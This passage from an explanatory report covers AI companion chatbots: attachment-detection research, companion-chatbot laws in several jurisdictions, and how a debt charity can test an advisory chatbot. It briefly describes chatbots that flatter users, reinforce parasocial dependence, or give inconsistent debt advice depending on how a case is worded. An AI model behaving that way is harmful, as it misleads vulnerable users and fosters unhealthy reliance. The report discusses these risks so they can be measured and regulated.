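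The sliders worked by adding instructions to the prompt, which can change a model's manner without improving its conduct. Turning up "decency" might produce the same bad recommendation in kinder words, and turning up "subservience" might produce more flattery. A developer could reduce this risk by letting users adjust tone and humour but not accuracy or willingness to disagree.

### Early warning of unhealthy attachment

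Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University want to detect harmful relationships with chatbots before they end in disaster. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes two sources of evidence they use. The first is court documents from cases of alleged harm, which describe how the conversations changed over time. The second is simulations in which AI systems play users with different characteristics and talk to a chatbot at length. Developers could eventually use such simulations to test a product before release, without exposing real people to it. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark with a similar purpose, uses conversations of several exchanges to test whether models reinforce parasocial behaviour, in which a user treats a one-sided relationship as mutual.

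Both kinds of evidence have gaps. Court cases involve the worst outcomes, so they can't show how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm. A simulated user may not become attached the way a person would. The project eventually aims to alert users that a conversation may be unhealthy, or to change how the chatbot responds.

An alert would have to be very accurate, because most users are not in trouble. Suppose 500 of an app's 100,000 users have a harmful attachment. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and 4,975 wrongly, so only about 7% of its alerts would be right. These numbers are invented, but any rare problem causes the same difficulty. *From Reliance to Overreliance* reports that dependency often involved turning to a companion more and more for reassurance, but many people also do this in an ordinary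 bad week.

The detector would also have to read intimate conversations, so users would lose some privacy. Changing the chatbot's replies seems a better first response than sending an alert. A suggestion to ring a friend does little harm to someone who didn't need it, but a message that their relationship looks unhealthy could upset them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California and New York regulate companion chatbots specifically. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243)*. An operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, so it need not notify an adult who knows that a companion is software. It must also maintain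 and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell all users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The preceding section, *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), bans companions that lack a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services.

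China's rules go further. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that five government departments issued them jointly. They apply to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a narrower duty but covers many more products. It requires providers of any AI system that interacts directly with people to make sure they know it is AI, unless this is obvious from context.

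| Law | In force since | Main requirements | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Regular reminders for all users; a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Disclosure, and conduct in a crisis |
| California | 1 January 2026 (annual reports from 1 July 2027) | Notice if users could be misled; regular reminders for known minors; a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Disclosure, and conduct in a crisis or with minors |
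| China | 15 July 2026 | Content rules, safety assessments, measures against addiction, extra protection for minors and elderly people | Mainly conduct; a humanlike manner brings a service within the rules |
| EU, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Disclosure |

Disclosure requirements rest on the weakest evidence. Trials of labels with much the same message found no detectable benefit, though a label may still help people who mistake a chatbot for a person. The crisis protocols are more promising because they require the system to act when a user is in danger. California's annual reports will count referrals to crisis services, which could show whether operators are acting on the law but not whether the referrals help.

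None of these disclosure or crisis rules would apply to the bank's chatbot. California's law exempts bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. The law may cover general assistants, since they can meet social needs and people use them for more than work, but a court would have to decide. The law's scope matters because people often start using AI for emotional support without planning to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for only five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from humans had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%, though these figures don't show whom they actually turned to for support.

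Lawyers in China also see problems with the scope of the measures. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the measures need clearer definitions and a better division of duties between companies. They would also consider a user's mental state when deciding who is vulnerable.

JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, written for Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features rather than content. A New York bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, takes that approach. The Virginia report also advises legislators to review what a law has achieved once it is in force. If a review found that the three-hour reminder did nothing, legislators could replace it.

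### How an organisation can check an adviser

Most organisations can't wait for better laws or fuller system cards. Suppose a debt charity wants a careful chatbot to answer its clients at night. "Careful" is too vague to test, but the charity has a specific worry: a client with rent arrears and a credit card bill may pay the card first, because the card company phones more often, and lose her home. The charity should therefore test whether the chatbot tells such clients to deal with the rent first, and decide in advance how many failures it will accept, such as 2 in 100. A personality score from the supplier can't replace this test, even if the questionnaire had enough reversed items.

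Next, the charity writes 200 realistic cases based on its old files, with the personal details changed. It runs each case in a new conversation, using the actual product and the instructions that clients will get. Each case appears once with the rent mentioned first and once with the card first, and further versions vary the wording and the client's sex. Suppose the chatbot is right 99% of the time when the rent comes first and 83% when the card does. A test that always listed the rent first would miss that the chatbot fails about one in six clients who mention the card first. The number of cases also matters, because a chatbot that makes no mistakes in 200 cases could still have a true failure rate of about 1.5%, and one that makes none in 50 cases could have a rate of 6%.

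People in debt are often frightened or ashamed, so the charity should repeat the test in long, emotional conversations. A staff member or another AI system plays a client who insists that the card company is the real danger, breaks down, or becomes rude. After 20 exchanges, the client asks what to pay first. The answer should be the same as in the short test, and the chatbot should still suggest speaking to a human adviser when the client needs one. Staff should read a good sample of these conversations themselves, because AI judges often disagree about them.

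The charity should keep its test cases private so that the supplier can't train on them. It should run them again after every change to the model, its instructions or its memory, and run a small set of them every week, because suppliers don't always announce updates. A rise from 4 failures in 200 cases to 6 could easily be chance, but a rise to 14 probably isn't. After a rise that large, the charity could return to the earlier version, if the supplier still offers it, or send questions about rent to its staff until the chatbot passes again.
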